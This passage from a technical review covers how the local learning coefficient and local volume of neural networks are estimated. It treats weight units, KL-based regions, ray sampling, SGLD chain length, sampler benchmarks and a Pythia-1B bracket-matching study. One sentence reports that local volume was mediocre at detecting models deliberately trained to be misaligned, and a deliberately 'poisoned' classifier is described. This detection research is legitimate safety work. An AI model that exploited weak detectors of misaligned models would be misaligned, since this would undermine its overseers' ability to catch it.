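Scaling by layer makes the discrepancy worse here because the one large weight increases the unit of length for its whole layer. Fan and colleagues scale their random perturbations by filter norms, which also depend on the size of the trained weights. Measures of this kind are invariant to fewer rescalings when they divide the weights into larger groups.

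The units also depend on when the size is measured. Ji and colleagues use the RMS size at the end of training for all checkpoints, so that a given displacement always means the same change in the weights. They list fixed coordinates among their study's limitations. Measuring the size again at each checkpoint would adjust for any rescaling during training, but a bias vector that starts at zero would then have no unit of length at first.

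### Measuring distance by the change in predictions

Dinh and colleagues argue that when moving the weights, one should control how much the network's behavior changes. They point out that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, does not depend on how one parametrizes the network. For a small displacement δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Rescaling the layers changes both F and δ, but the changes cancel and this quantity stays the same.

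Suppose the loss is itself this divergence, and replace the round pull with (γ/2) δᵀFδ. Both the loss and the pull are then proportional to a direction's curvature μ, which cancels. Each direction with positive curvature contributes

½ · τ / (τ + γ)

With τ nine times γ, this is 0.45 at every point of the uv = 1 valley.

This invariance causes two problems. First, redundant directions have zero length in the new metric, which Dinh and colleagues describe as singular. Nothing then confines the draws along these directions, so the target distribution may not exist. Second, the curvature threshold disappears, so a direction that barely affects the predictions counts as much as one that changes them drastically. Adding a weak pull of equal strength in every direction restores the confinement and the threshold, but also the dependence on units.

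Using the KL divergence as the loss is a separate choice. Ji and colleagues measure the loss of a perturbed network by its divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum even in the middle of training, and the estimate cannot fall below zero. Furman and Lau similarly used each network's current outputs as the correct answers for deep linear networks partway through training. Both methods remove the slope at w*, but the curvature still depends on the units of the weights, so a round neighborhood gives different results for rescaled copies of the same network.

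### Freeing only some of the weights

A neighborhood can also include changes to only a few of the weights, with the rest fixed at their trained values. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces the weight-refined LLC, which varies only the weights in one component of a network, and applies it to the attention heads of small two-layer transformers. The heads' weight-refined LLCs follow similar curves early in training and then separate, with distinctive patterns for different types of head.

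The result is the complexity of the component with the rest of the network held fixed, not its share of the total. In the two-weight example, the LLC is 1/2 whether only u, only v, or both are free to vary. The direction that makes the pair redundant requires both weights to move, so freezing either one removes it.

Ji and colleagues show that, for a quadratic loss, the joint estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the separate estimates. The two are equal only if no directions in different components affect the loss together. For the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum, so by this measure these heads overlap far less than u and v do.

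Units matter even more when the aim is to compare components. At τr² = 0.1, the estimates for u and v are both 0.083 at (1, 1). At (4, 0.25), they are 0.006 for u and 0.381 for v, a ratio of about 62, although both still have an LLC of 1/2. An estimate for a whole attention head is less affected, because doubling its value matrix and halving its output matrix changes only weights within that head. This rescaling can still change the head's total, as it did for the pair, but it does not transfer complexity from one head to another.

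### Sampling at right angles to the gradient

The free directions need not line up with individual weights. When w* lies on a slope, a sampler can stay in the hyperplane through w* perpendicular to the gradient at w*. The loss has no slope at w* within this hyperplane, so the draws no longer drift downhill to first order. On the linear slope from the earlier section, the restricted estimate is 0, whereas the Gaussian estimate was −100. In a quadratic bowl, the restriction lowers the estimate by at most 1/2.

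Researchers have used this method to follow networks through training on modular addition, computing the gradient once at the start of each chain. The restricted estimates followed the test loss closely, even though the sampler used only training data, and the restriction seemed to make this pattern more robust. The training loss was also changing at the time, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to the geometry alone.

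The hyperplane does not depend on the units of the layers. Rescaling a layer by α multiplies its part of a displacement by α and divides its part of the gradient by α, so a displacement at right angles to the gradient stays at right angles to it. The units do affect how the draws spread within the hyperplane, as in any round neighborhood.

A flat hyperplane also cannot follow a curved valley. At the point (1, 2) in the two-weight example, uv is 2 and the loss is 1. The line at right angles to the gradient runs through the points (1 + s, 2 − 2s), where uv = 2(1 − s²) and the loss is (1 − 2s²)². The loss falls in both directions from s = 0, so the estimate can still be negative. At (1, 0.5), where uv is too small instead of too large, the loss along the corresponding line is ¼(1 + s²)², which rises in both directions, and the estimate approaches 1/2 for large τ. Both lines start out in the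 direction that rescales the two weights, and the loss would stay the same if the sampler could follow the curve on which uv is constant.

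## Regions defined by what the network still does

Boxes, balls and Gaussian pulls limit how far the weights move, but a neighborhood can also be defined by how much the network's behavior changes. This neighborhood contains every weight setting whose loss or outputs stay within a stated tolerance of the trained network's, and its size is the measurement. The size is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and the usual method searches only along straight lines from the trained weights, which reintroduces a geometric restriction. Numbers below without a named source are hand calculations.

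### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the size of such a region the local volume. They take one network as the anchor and compare other weight settings with it by computing the KL divergence between the anchor's predictions and each setting's predictions, averaged over a set of inputs. A setting can belong to the region only if this average divergence is below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). As in the study by Ji and colleagues, the measure has its minimum at the anchor even partway through training. It can also be computed without knowing the correct answers for the inputs.

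The region's size depends on the measure used. A uniform measure gives ordinary volume, which is infinite if some weight has no effect. Scherlis and Belrose found such weights in a network that reads handwritten digits, because the test images never use certain pixels. They instead used the Gaussian distribution that supplies the initial weights before training. The local volume is then the probability that a random initialization lands in the region, and its negative logarithm measures the information needed to specify the network's behavior to within the tolerance.

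The estimate starts with a random direction u of length 1. A binary search along this ray finds the distance r(u) at which the cost reaches the cutoff. With d weights and a uniform measure,

volume = (volume of the unit ball) · E[ r(u)^d ]

where the average runs over all directions. With a Gaussian measure, an integral of the Gaussian density along the ray replaces r(u)^d. Most of the published results use 100 rays per measurement.

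### Why random rays miss most of the volume

Because the formula raises the radius to the power d, a few long directions can account for almost all of the volume. An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a half-width of 1 along 900 axes and 100 along the other 100 has 10^200 times the volume of the unit ball. A random ray has only about 10% of its squared length in the long axes, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 1.054. From that distance, the formula gives a volume about 10^23 times that of the unit ball, which is 177 orders of magnitude too small. Nearly all of the volume lies along rays with about 99.9% of their squared length in the long axes, and the chance of drawing such a ray is about 1 in 10^1300. Drawing a thousand rays instead of one would typically raise the estimate by only about ten orders of magnitude.

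Scherlis and Belrose derive the general rule for ellipsoids. The squared length of a typical ray is the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, while the volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger unless all the half-widths are equal. For a quadratic cost with Hessian H and cutoff ε, the rule becomes

r² ≈ 2εd / trace(H)

The length of a typical ray therefore depends on the Hessian only through its trace, the same sum of curvatures that determines a prior-dominated LLC estimate. An estimate from plain rays is close to a flatness measure unless it includes an exceptionally long ray.

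The average of r(u)^d is unbiased only because extremely rare rays contribute enormous values. In a finite sample, the longest ray largely determines the average, which is almost always too low. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m or more orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so the estimate is in practice a lower bound.

### Sampling the long directions more often

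To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose use importance sampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P that stretches it along the flatter directions, rescale the result to length 1 and search for the boundary as before. They then divide r^d by |Pu|^d, where |Pu| is the length of Pu, to correct for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid example, a P that matched the axes would give the exact volume from a single ray.

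Choosing P requires an estimate of the curvature for each weight. The optimizer Adam already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and Scherlis and Belrose use this as a substitute for the diagonal of the Hessian. They can compare choices of P easily, since the largest volume estimate is almost certainly the most accurate.

On a small network, Adam's averages worked about as well as the Hessian's true diagonal, and both did much better than plain rays. The full Hessian of the KL cost, which would be ideal if that cost were quadratic, gave results close to those of plain rays. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that its flattest directions may be slightly misaligned with the region's longest ones, but have no explanation for why the diagonal does so much better.

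They conclude that earlier volume estimates were too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Importance sampling reduces this error but does not eliminate it, and they do not know how much remains.

### Results on three networks

| Network | Weights | Inputs used for the KL cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto variant, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
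| Pythia 31M, a language model | About 31 million | 20 texts, 10,926 tokens |

For the trained Pythia model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 39 bits per weight. An ordinary 32-bit number stores only 24 significant bits, and rounding a network's weights to that precision normally has almost no effect on its predictions. Either many of the trained weights lie far in the tails of the initialization distribution, or the estimate is still much too low.

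Pythia's local volume dropped quickly at the start of training, then shrank smoothly and roughly exponentially. Plain and preconditioned rays gave parallel curves. As the volume shrinks, a random initialization becomes less likely to match the network's behavior.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" ConvNeXt, with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. It fit the ordinary training data but generalized worse. Its local volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but fell below it at around 30,000 steps, about when the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison images diverged. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume with both kinds of rays, even when the KL divergence was computed only on clean training images.

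EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, later tested whether local volume predicts how networks learn, varying depth, activation function and weight scale. Training on modular addition usually lowered the volume, but networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes even though more of the GELU networks grokked.

In another follow-up, EleutherAI used local volume to look for unusual inputs and scored each method by how often it ranked an unusual input above a normal one. Treating inputs with small volumes as unusual scored 0.38, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A more elaborate version scored 0.57, and the best alternative scored 0.76. Local volume was also mediocre at detecting models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The group has no current plans to continue this research.

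### Only straight lines count

The ray method measures a star-shaped region, in which the straight line from the anchor to any other point in the region stays inside it. The method excludes a point with the same predictions as the anchor if the cost exceeds the cutoff anywhere on the line between them.

For the two-weight loss (uv − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both have zero loss, but the loss reaches about 0.32 halfway along the straight line between them. With (1, 1) as the anchor and a cutoff of 0.1, the region excludes the second point, even though the curve uv = 1 connects the two points at zero loss.

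This restriction can also change the exponent. Fan and colleagues derive an exact area for the star-shaped region in this model. The area is about 0.243 at a cutoff of 0.01 and 0.0078 at 0.0001, so it shrinks by a factor of 31 when the cutoff shrinks by a factor of 100. In a fixed small ball, the low-loss area would shrink by a factor of 10. The star-shaped area scales as ε^(3/4), although the LLC is 1/2, because the valley bends away from its tangent and a straight line along the tangent leaves the low-loss strip at a distance proportional to ε^(1/4).

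Scherlis and Belrose argue that KL regions are more compact than regions of low training loss and fit a star shape better. That may hold in practice, but using KL does not straighten this valley, because if the model predicts a number with fixed Gaussian noise, its KL divergence is proportional to (uv − 1)².

The restriction also matters in physics, where a basin is the set of particle arrangements that settle into the same packing. In *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings* (2026), straight lines from a basin's minimum repeatedly leave and re-enter the basin. A star-shaped region contains only the part of each line before the first exit.

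### Volume at one cutoff and the LLC

When the volume law holds with m = 1, the full low-loss volume near the anchor satisfies

log V(ε) ≈ log c + λ log ε

The volume V at a single cutoff ε depends on both the constant c and the LLC, λ. As ε goes to zero, the slope of log V against log ε approaches λ.

Unlike the LLC, the local volume depends heavily on the measure. Suppose a network has a million weights, each about as large as one standard deviation of the Gaussian initialization distribution. If a rescaled copy computes the same function with weights twice as large, the Gaussian density at its anchor is lower by about 650,000 orders of magnitude.

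The constant c also appears in the free energy from the section on the Gaussian pull. The term λ log n contains the LLC, and the next term, which does not grow with n, contains −log c. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction to the LLC, argues that the scaling of the volume matters more than the volume itself. This is correct in the limit of many examples, because any difference in λ eventually outweighs any difference in c.

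At finite n, a difference in the constant term can outweigh a difference in the LLC. Researchers who discussed local volume in public disagreed about how often this happens. With a million examples, log n is about 14, so a difference of 1 in the LLC changes the free energy by about 14, and a larger difference in the constant term would outweigh it. Such differences are plausible because the volumes of real networks differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. For example, if one network has an LLC of 100 and another has an LLC of 101 but a constant 10^10 times as large, the second has the larger volume at every cutoff above 10^(−10) where the law holds.

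Scherlis and Belrose tried to estimate the LLC of Pythia directly from how local volume scales with the cutoff. They found a slope consistent with d/2, the value for a bowl curved in every direction. ConvNeXt gave a similar slope for cutoffs between 0.00001 and 0.01. Other LLC estimates for real networks are lower than d/2. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference to the KL cost or to the Gaussian measure, which limits the contribution of flat directions.

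Measuring along random rays could also explain a slope of d/2. If the loss grows quadratically along a ray, the radius r at which it reaches the cutoff ε is proportional to √ε, so r^d is proportional to ε^(d/2). This holds even for a highly redundant network, because almost every random ray includes some movement in curved directions. Suppose a network has a million weights, half of them are unused, and the loss is quadratic in the rest. The LLC is 250,000, but random rays give a slope of 500,000, as long as they reach the cutoff well before the Gaussian measure limits them. A measured slope of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that a network has no redundancy.

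Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume with SGLD instead of rays. As τ increases, the logarithm of the tempered distribution's total weight falls at a rate equal to the average excess loss. Measuring that average at a series of τ values and adding up the resulting changes in the logarithm would give the volume. They expect this to be much slower than using rays, but possibly accurate enough to check the ray estimates.

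### Networks trained on more data

Fan and colleagues used rays to test whether networks with larger volumes generalize better. They required the training loss to stay below 0.1, or below 0.01 for modular arithmetic, instead of using a KL cutoff. Each measurement used 500 random directions scaled by filter norms. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured all of them using the loss on the same small training set.

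On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks trained on only 60 images had the largest volumes in the loss landscape of those 60 images. Networks trained on all 60,000 images also fit those 60 but had much smaller volumes. Their test accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for the networks trained on 60 images, so larger volume went with worse generalization. The same was true on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was 52.8% with the full training set and 19.7% with a thousandth of it.

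When the amount of data was fixed, networks with larger volumes mostly generalized better. Smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat minima, both gave larger volumes and higher test accuracy. Adding mislabeled examples gave smaller volumes and worse generalization, though on CIFAR-10 small amounts did not always shrink the volume.

These results make sense if volume partly reflects how much a network has had to fit. Extra examples add constraints whether their labels are right or wrong. Fan and colleagues found that wrong labels shrink the volume more than right ones do, but a small volume alone is not enough to tell which kind a network learned from.

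Measured on the data each network was trained on, the longest ray on MNIST shrank in proportion to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. With α = −0.184, ten times as much data shortens that ray by about 34%. For a network with about 235,000 weights, this reduces the estimated volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent depended on how they measured the region:

| Measurement of MNIST networks | α |
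|---|---|
| 500 directions, loss below 0.1, filter norms | −0.184 |
| 50 directions instead of 500 | −0.189 |
| Loss below 0.01 instead of 0.1 | −0.265 |
| No scaling by filter norms | −0.086 |

The number of directions barely changed the exponent, but the loss cutoff and the units of the weights changed it considerably. The trend went the same way in all four cases.

In modular arithmetic, volumes shrank steadily while the networks grokked and test accuracy rose. In experiments by Cullen and colleagues on different networks, the LLC estimate and the Hessian trace moved in opposite directions after grokking. A ray estimate that mostly follows the trace could similarly disagree with an LLC estimate, indicating growing complexity while the LLC estimate indicates falling complexity.

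The networks that training found sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on more data, both on modular arithmetic and on classifying points along a spiral. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can together take up more volume than one large region, so training could still favor solutions with a large total volume.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimate total volumes without an anchor. They trained networks with 76,000 to 152,000 two-valued weights on 30, 300 or 600 images. They run a random walk through weight space and correct it to make combinations of training and test accuracy less likely the more often it has visited them, until it visits all combinations about equally. They then use these corrections to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination.

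Pakman and colleagues then compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly with the test accuracy that gradient training reached. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew. This supports the idea that total volume helps explain generalization with larger training sets, but it does not show that an individual network with a larger local volume generalizes better.

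### The case for local volumes

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that star-shaped volumes underestimate the true ones but give three reasons to use them anyway. Differences between networks can be much larger than the errors, and the method needs only repeated evaluations of the loss. A local volume may also be more meaningful than the full one, because the full low-loss region can be infinite and can contain networks with very different test losses.

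The argument about errors works only if the errors are similar for the networks being compared. If the 100 long axes of the earlier ellipsoid were ten times longer, its true volume would grow by a factor of 10^100, but the estimate from a typical ray would grow by only about 0.5%. Two networks could therefore differ enormously in volume but have almost identical estimates from plain rays. Comparing plain and preconditioned rays, as Scherlis and Belrose did for the poisoned network, is a useful check. But their plain estimate for the normal network depended on one exceptionally long ray, so the agreement between the plain and preconditioned results is less reassuring than it seems.

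The argument for measuring locally is stronger, since the size of a region is not very informative about one network if the region also contains networks that behave differently. But this argument does not justify the restriction to straight lines, because networks along a curved valley can make identical predictions. A KL cutoff excludes networks with different predictions on the chosen inputs without requiring the region to be star-shaped.

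Some behavioral regions are common enough near the trained weights to measure by sampling random points and counting how many fall inside. *Neural Thickets* (2026) samples random perturbations of pretrained models and tests which ones improve performance on a task. These make up a negligible share of the neighborhood in small models but a substantial share in large, well-trained ones. Selecting the best perturbed models and combining their predictions by majority vote was competitive with standard methods for further training. Counting does not require rays or a star-shaped region, but the share depends on the distribution of the perturbations, so the choice of neighborhood again affects the result.

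## When the chain is too short to reach its target distribution

A neighborhood defined by a formula, such as a Gaussian pull of strength γ, describes the distribution that a sampler approaches after many steps. A short chain started at w* may cover a much smaller region, whose size depends on the step size and the number of steps. Changing γ can then have almost no effect on the estimate. Numbers below without a named source are hand calculations.

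### How far a chain travels

Leave out the loss and let u be the displacement of one weight from w*. With step size h and a Gaussian pull, the SGLD update is

u(s+1) = (1 − hγ/2) · u(s) + √h · η(s)

Each step shrinks the displacement by a fraction hγ/2 and adds noise with variance h. For small hγ, the variance after s steps is

(1 − e^(−hγs)) / γ

At first, the variance of each weight after s steps is close to hs, so noise alone spreads each weight by about √(hs). The pull takes effect over about 2/(hγ) steps, by which time the variance has reached 86% of its long-run value, 1/γ.

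Ji and colleagues ran 160 steps on Pythia-1B with h = 0.00001 and γ = 100, and nearly all their estimates were negative. At these settings, noise alone gives a spread of 0.04. The pull eventually holds the spread at 0.1, but this takes about 2,000 steps.

| Steps | Spread per weight | γ with the same long-run spread |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.038 | 676 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 158 |
| 2,000 | 0.093 | 116 |
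| 10,000 | 0.100 | 100 |

Lowering γ from 100 to 1 makes the specified neighborhood ten times wider, but after 160 steps the chain's actual spread is only 4% wider.

The loss speeds up settling in steep directions. A quadratic direction with curvature μ has stiffness k = τμ, and after s steps it contributes

k / (2(k + γ)) · (1 − e^(−h(k+γ)s))

to the LLC estimate. If the chain is too short for the pull to matter, the curvature threshold is about 1/(τhs) instead of γ/τ. With τ = 1,000 and the 160-step chain above, the threshold is about 0.6, not 0.1.

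In a short, prior-dominated chain, the estimate is therefore proportional to the step size and barely depends on γ. Cullen and colleagues warn that a very small step can freeze the chain and produce an estimate near zero. Their estimates varied with γ, which suggests the pull had taken effect over much of the range they tested.

The loss can level off before the whole distribution has settled. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses chains of 6,000 steps with h = 0.000001, γ = 200 and τ = 1,000, long enough for the average regret (which replaces the loss) to level off. At these settings, a direction with curvature 1 settles in about 1,700 steps, but flat directions, where only the pull acts, take about 10,000. They can still be spreading when the chain ends, without changing the regret.

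### Steep directions limit the step size

A larger step makes a chain travel farther, but steep directions limit how large it can be. When the loss holds a direction much more tightly than the pull does, the long-run contribution of a chain with finite steps is

½ / (1 − hk/4)

The correct contribution is ½, but at hk = 0.2 the chain gives 0.526, and at hk = 4 or more it diverges. Cai derives the same error for the loss u² and measures 0.5275 in a simulation with an exact target of 0.526.

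Suppose we keep hk at 0.2, where k is the stiffness of the steepest direction. The pull then takes 10·k/γ steps. With τ = 10,000 and a largest curvature of 100, this is 100,000 steps when γ = 100 and 10 million when γ = 1.

Ji and colleagues ran into this conflict even with exact gradients and a rule that rejects some steps to remove the step-size error. They sampled 630 pairs of distributions, one based on the real loss and the other on its quadratic approximation. In 405 pairs, both distributions passed the convergence checks. The failures were concentrated among wide neighborhoods around the network's MLP blocks and at τ of 100,000 or more, where the steepest directions forced a small step and the chain moved slowly along the others.

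### Burn-in, noise and the averaging window

Researchers discard the start of a chain as burn-in because it still reflects the starting point. The early losses are too low if w* is a minimum, and too high if the chain starts above the minimum. Cai's chains for the loss u²v² start at (0.2, 0.2), where τ times the excess loss is 16. The target value is about 0.43, but the average estimate was 3.31 with a very small step size, 100,000 steps and a 30% burn-in. A step size 500 times as large gave 0.398.

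The averaging window also matters if the loss is still rising. Ji and colleagues compared averages over all 160 steps with averages over the last 60 in a sweep of single components of Pythia-1B. Among estimates above 0.1, the median ratio of the later window's value to the full window's was 1.89. A loss that rises in proportion to the number of steps would give a ratio of 1.63, so the typical loss rose somewhat faster than that. In 90.5% of cases, the loss was still rising during the last 60 steps. The ranking of the components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two windows.

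Computing gradients on small random batches adds noise to every step. If the gradient for one weight has a batch-to-batch standard deviation of σ, the total noise variance is multiplied by 1 + hτ²σ²/4. With τ = 10,000, h = 0.000001 and σ = 0.1, the estimate is 25% too high in directions that have settled. Halving the step size h or doubling the batch size halves the excess.

Noise in the loss values causes a separate error. The estimate multiplies any error in L(w*) by τ, so an error of 0.001 shifts it by 72 at τ = 72,000. Replacing L(w*) with the lowest noisy loss along the path is also risky, because that loss tends to be one that noise has pushed down. In Cai's test on u², this replacement gave an estimate of 11.0 instead of about 0.53.

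Evaluation noise can reverse a trend. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Cai estimated that this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance statistic at epoch 40. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected statistic fell in every network, while the corrected one rose.

### Which check reveals which fault

| Fault | Effect on the estimate | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Chain too short | Usually too low if w* is a minimum | The loss is still rising, or the spread is close to √(hs) |
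| Step too large | Too high, or the chain diverges | Halve the step and double the number of steps |
| Noisy gradients | Too high | Use larger batches |
| Error in L(w*) | Shifted by τ times the error | Evaluate L(w*) on all the data |
| Lower loss nearby | Too low or negative | The loss falls below its starting value |

The spread is the distance from w* divided by √d. A value near √(hs) means most weights are still diffusing freely, and a value near 1/√γ means the pull has taken effect. In Cai's digit classifiers, the spread stayed close to the intended radius at every checkpoint where Cai compared several radii. Cai adds that this does not prove the step size is small enough.

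If all the chains start at w*, they may agree because none has moved far, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have reached the target distribution. For their main measurements at the end of training, Ji and colleagues instead started four chains at independent random points in the neighborhood. They required R-hat, which compares variation between chains with variation within them, to be below 1.01. Their version also compares the two halves of each chain, so it can detect a steady rise that all the chains share. They also required an effective sample size of at least 400, meaning that the correlated draws carried at least as much information as 400 independent ones.

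The *DevInterp* library (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) returns the estimate from each chain and the loss at every step, so two of these checks need no extra sampling. Its introductory example uses four chains of 200 draws. A chain can keep moving slowly along a valley of equal loss long after the loss has leveled off, and none of the checks rules this out.

### A benchmark with known answers

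Known LLCs allow a more direct test. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks:

- SGLD uses one step size for all weights.
- RMSPropSGLD divides each weight's step size by a running estimate of its typical gradient size.
- AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps.
- SGHMC gives the weights velocity and friction.
- SGNHT also uses velocity but adjusts the friction automatically.

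Their main test used the most degenerate optima in networks of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. The largest had up to 40 layers. For each size they generated 100 problems and ran one chain per problem, with γ = 1, τ of about 72,000 and batches of 500 examples. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, and they discarded the first 90%. They measured the relative error, which is the estimate minus the true LLC, divided by the true LLC.

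Every sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD achieved this over a wider range and were better at combining low average error with low variability. With SGLD, many chains diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. The adaptive samplers' advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

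SGLD's difficulty is consistent with the conflict between reach and stability. If the inputs are uniform between −10 and 10 and the layers roughly preserve their size, the steepest curvature is at least about 67. At τ = 72,000, SGLD is stable only for h below about 0.0000008. At that step size, γ's pull would need 2.4 million steps to take effect. After 50,000 steps, the chain would have spread by about 0.2 in the flat directions, compared with 1 in the long run, so its short length would keep the measurement local, rather than γ. The estimate could still be accurate, because the curvature threshold 1/(τhs) would be only about 0.0003.

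The samplers ranked differently in a separate test on networks of up to about 10,000 weights. This test included generic settings, which are less degenerate. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall. SGLD did well at generic settings but underestimated the LLC at special ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated it at generic settings, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why.

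One possible cause is that the adaptive step sizes change as the chain moves. Fixed step sizes affect only the sampler's path, as the earlier discussion of units showed. Step sizes that depend on the current weights require a correction term, which the benchmark's samplers omit. Without it, a one-dimensional chain visits each point in proportion to the target density divided by the local step size. These samplers take smaller steps where gradients are larger, so they spend too much time at high loss. If the step size followed the gradient instantly, a quadratic direction would contribute 1 instead of ½. The running average and gradient noise both weaken this effect. This could explain the direction of the error but not why it is larger at generic settings.

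### Why convergence theory does not cover these networks

Theorems about SGLD usually assume that the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, or limit its growth in another way. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the training loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with more than one layer its gradient grows faster than linearly and these assumptions fail. They also cite a theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues showing that Langevin sampling with a fixed step size diverges when the gradient grows this fast.

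A chain that would eventually diverge can still be useful, as with the loss x⁴. Ignoring noise and the pull, one step changes x to x(1 − 2hτx²). If x² is greater than 1/(hτ), the step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than before, and the next step overshoots by more. With h = 0.000001 and τ = 10,000, this happens when |x| exceeds 10, but the draws normally stay within a few tenths of zero. Noise would eventually push an endless chain past that threshold, but a chain of 50,000 steps has almost no chance of reaching it.

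Accurate results from finite chains therefore do not contradict the theorem. A convergence proof for a bounded region would not fully explain them, because the Gaussian pull does not create a boundary. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that the theory should address local sampling. The formulas above give a chain's reach only in flat and quadratic directions, not along the curved valleys of a real network.

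### Do the results carry over to transformers?

Scale, ordering and one direct comparison support carrying the results over. Samplers recovered known LLCs in networks of up to 100 million weights. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers also ordered pairs of LLCs correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did. Good ordering appeared at smaller steps than good accuracy did. Ordering matters because many studies only measure whether complexity rises or falls during training.

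Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a small transformer with four attention layers, trained on text. They followed one attention head through training, using step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes and fewer spikes in the loss. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed outright, while SGLD could give plausible but inaccurate values. The comparison shows that RMSPropSGLD is more stable, but not that it is more accurate, because the head's true LLC is unknown and a sampler with a consistent bias would also produce consistent curves.

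The benchmark's networks are also easier to sample in several ways. Every chain starts at an exact optimum of the population loss, whereas a chain on a trained transformer may start where the gradient is not zero. The benchmark's random matrices stretch or shrink any direction by at most a factor of 1.65, which keeps the layers on similar scales, but training does not guarantee this. Hitchcock and Hoogland also note that deep linear networks do not show every kind of degeneracy. In these networks the LLC always equals half the number of independent constraints on the weights, while in general it can be lower.

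The sampler settings also differ. The benchmark's curvature threshold is about 0.000014, compared with 30 in Chen and Murfet's settings for Pythia-6.9B, so accuracy on the benchmark is only weak evidence that estimates made with their settings are accurate.

The largest networks in the benchmark have 2 to 40 layers and widths from 500 to 3,000, so their true LLCs can differ by large factors, which makes the ordering result easier to achieve. The LLCs of two checkpoints of one transformer may differ by only a few percent, and a bias that changes during training could reverse their order.

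*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* narrows down the sampler settings by matching known LLCs on the same deep linear network and data that it goes on to study, so it does not need to carry results over from another setting. For a large transformer, there are no known LLCs to match. The benchmark is good evidence that adaptive step sizes make sampling easier to tune in large networks, but it does not establish that an LLC estimate for a transformer is accurate, or that small differences between checkpoints are real.

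## A test of sampling radius in Pythia-1B

Researchers can check how far the sampled weights moved from w*, and whether the network still makes the same predictions there, without knowing a large transformer's LLC. Ji and colleagues did both for Pythia-1B. At commonly used settings, their chains moved the weights by several times the typical weight size, and none preserved the network's predictions. Numbers below without a named source are hand calculations.

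### Bracket matching

In a string such as ( [ ] ), every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Ji and colleagues gave Pythia-1B random strings with two or four types of bracket and scored its predictions wherever a closing bracket came next. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping the open brackets in a list called a stack, so researchers know the correct value of every intermediate quantity.

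At the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a small network that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components. Each head has about 2.1 million weights, and each MLP has about 33.6 million. The model's developers released 154 checkpoints from training.

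Ji and colleagues first identified the components that perform the task, mainly by ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero and measuring how much worse the model performs. They assigned roles to 26 components in five stages, from reading the current token to shaping the final prediction. To test this on new strings, they removed the directions that encode the stack from the outputs of the early components. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. None of this work used the shape of the loss, so the geometric measurements can be checked against the circuit independently.

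### The region where predictions stay the same

The geometric measurements vary one component at a time, in units of each tensor's root-mean-square (RMS) size. A displacement of the weights lies inside the region if it meets four limits:

- The KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
- The cross-entropy loss changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points.
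- No tensor moves by more than half its RMS size.

The first three limits apply both at positions where a closing bracket comes next and across all positions. The displacement must also pass when shortened to half and to a quarter of its length, which partly restricts the region to points that a straight line from w* can reach.

The cutoffs are conventions, though Ji and colleagues fixed them before comparing checkpoints. In a quadratic bowl, doubling the KL cutoff would widen the region by only 41%, so a moderately different cutoff would still exclude a chain that had moved several times the typical weight size.

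### How far the chains moved

The displacement test used five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two 160-step chains for each of these 24 cases. In the four settings with γ = 100, τ was 636 (Watanabe's temperature for 5,475 scored positions) or 1,700. The table gives the median distance moved, in units of the typical weight size, and the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint. Without perturbation, that loss is 1.38.

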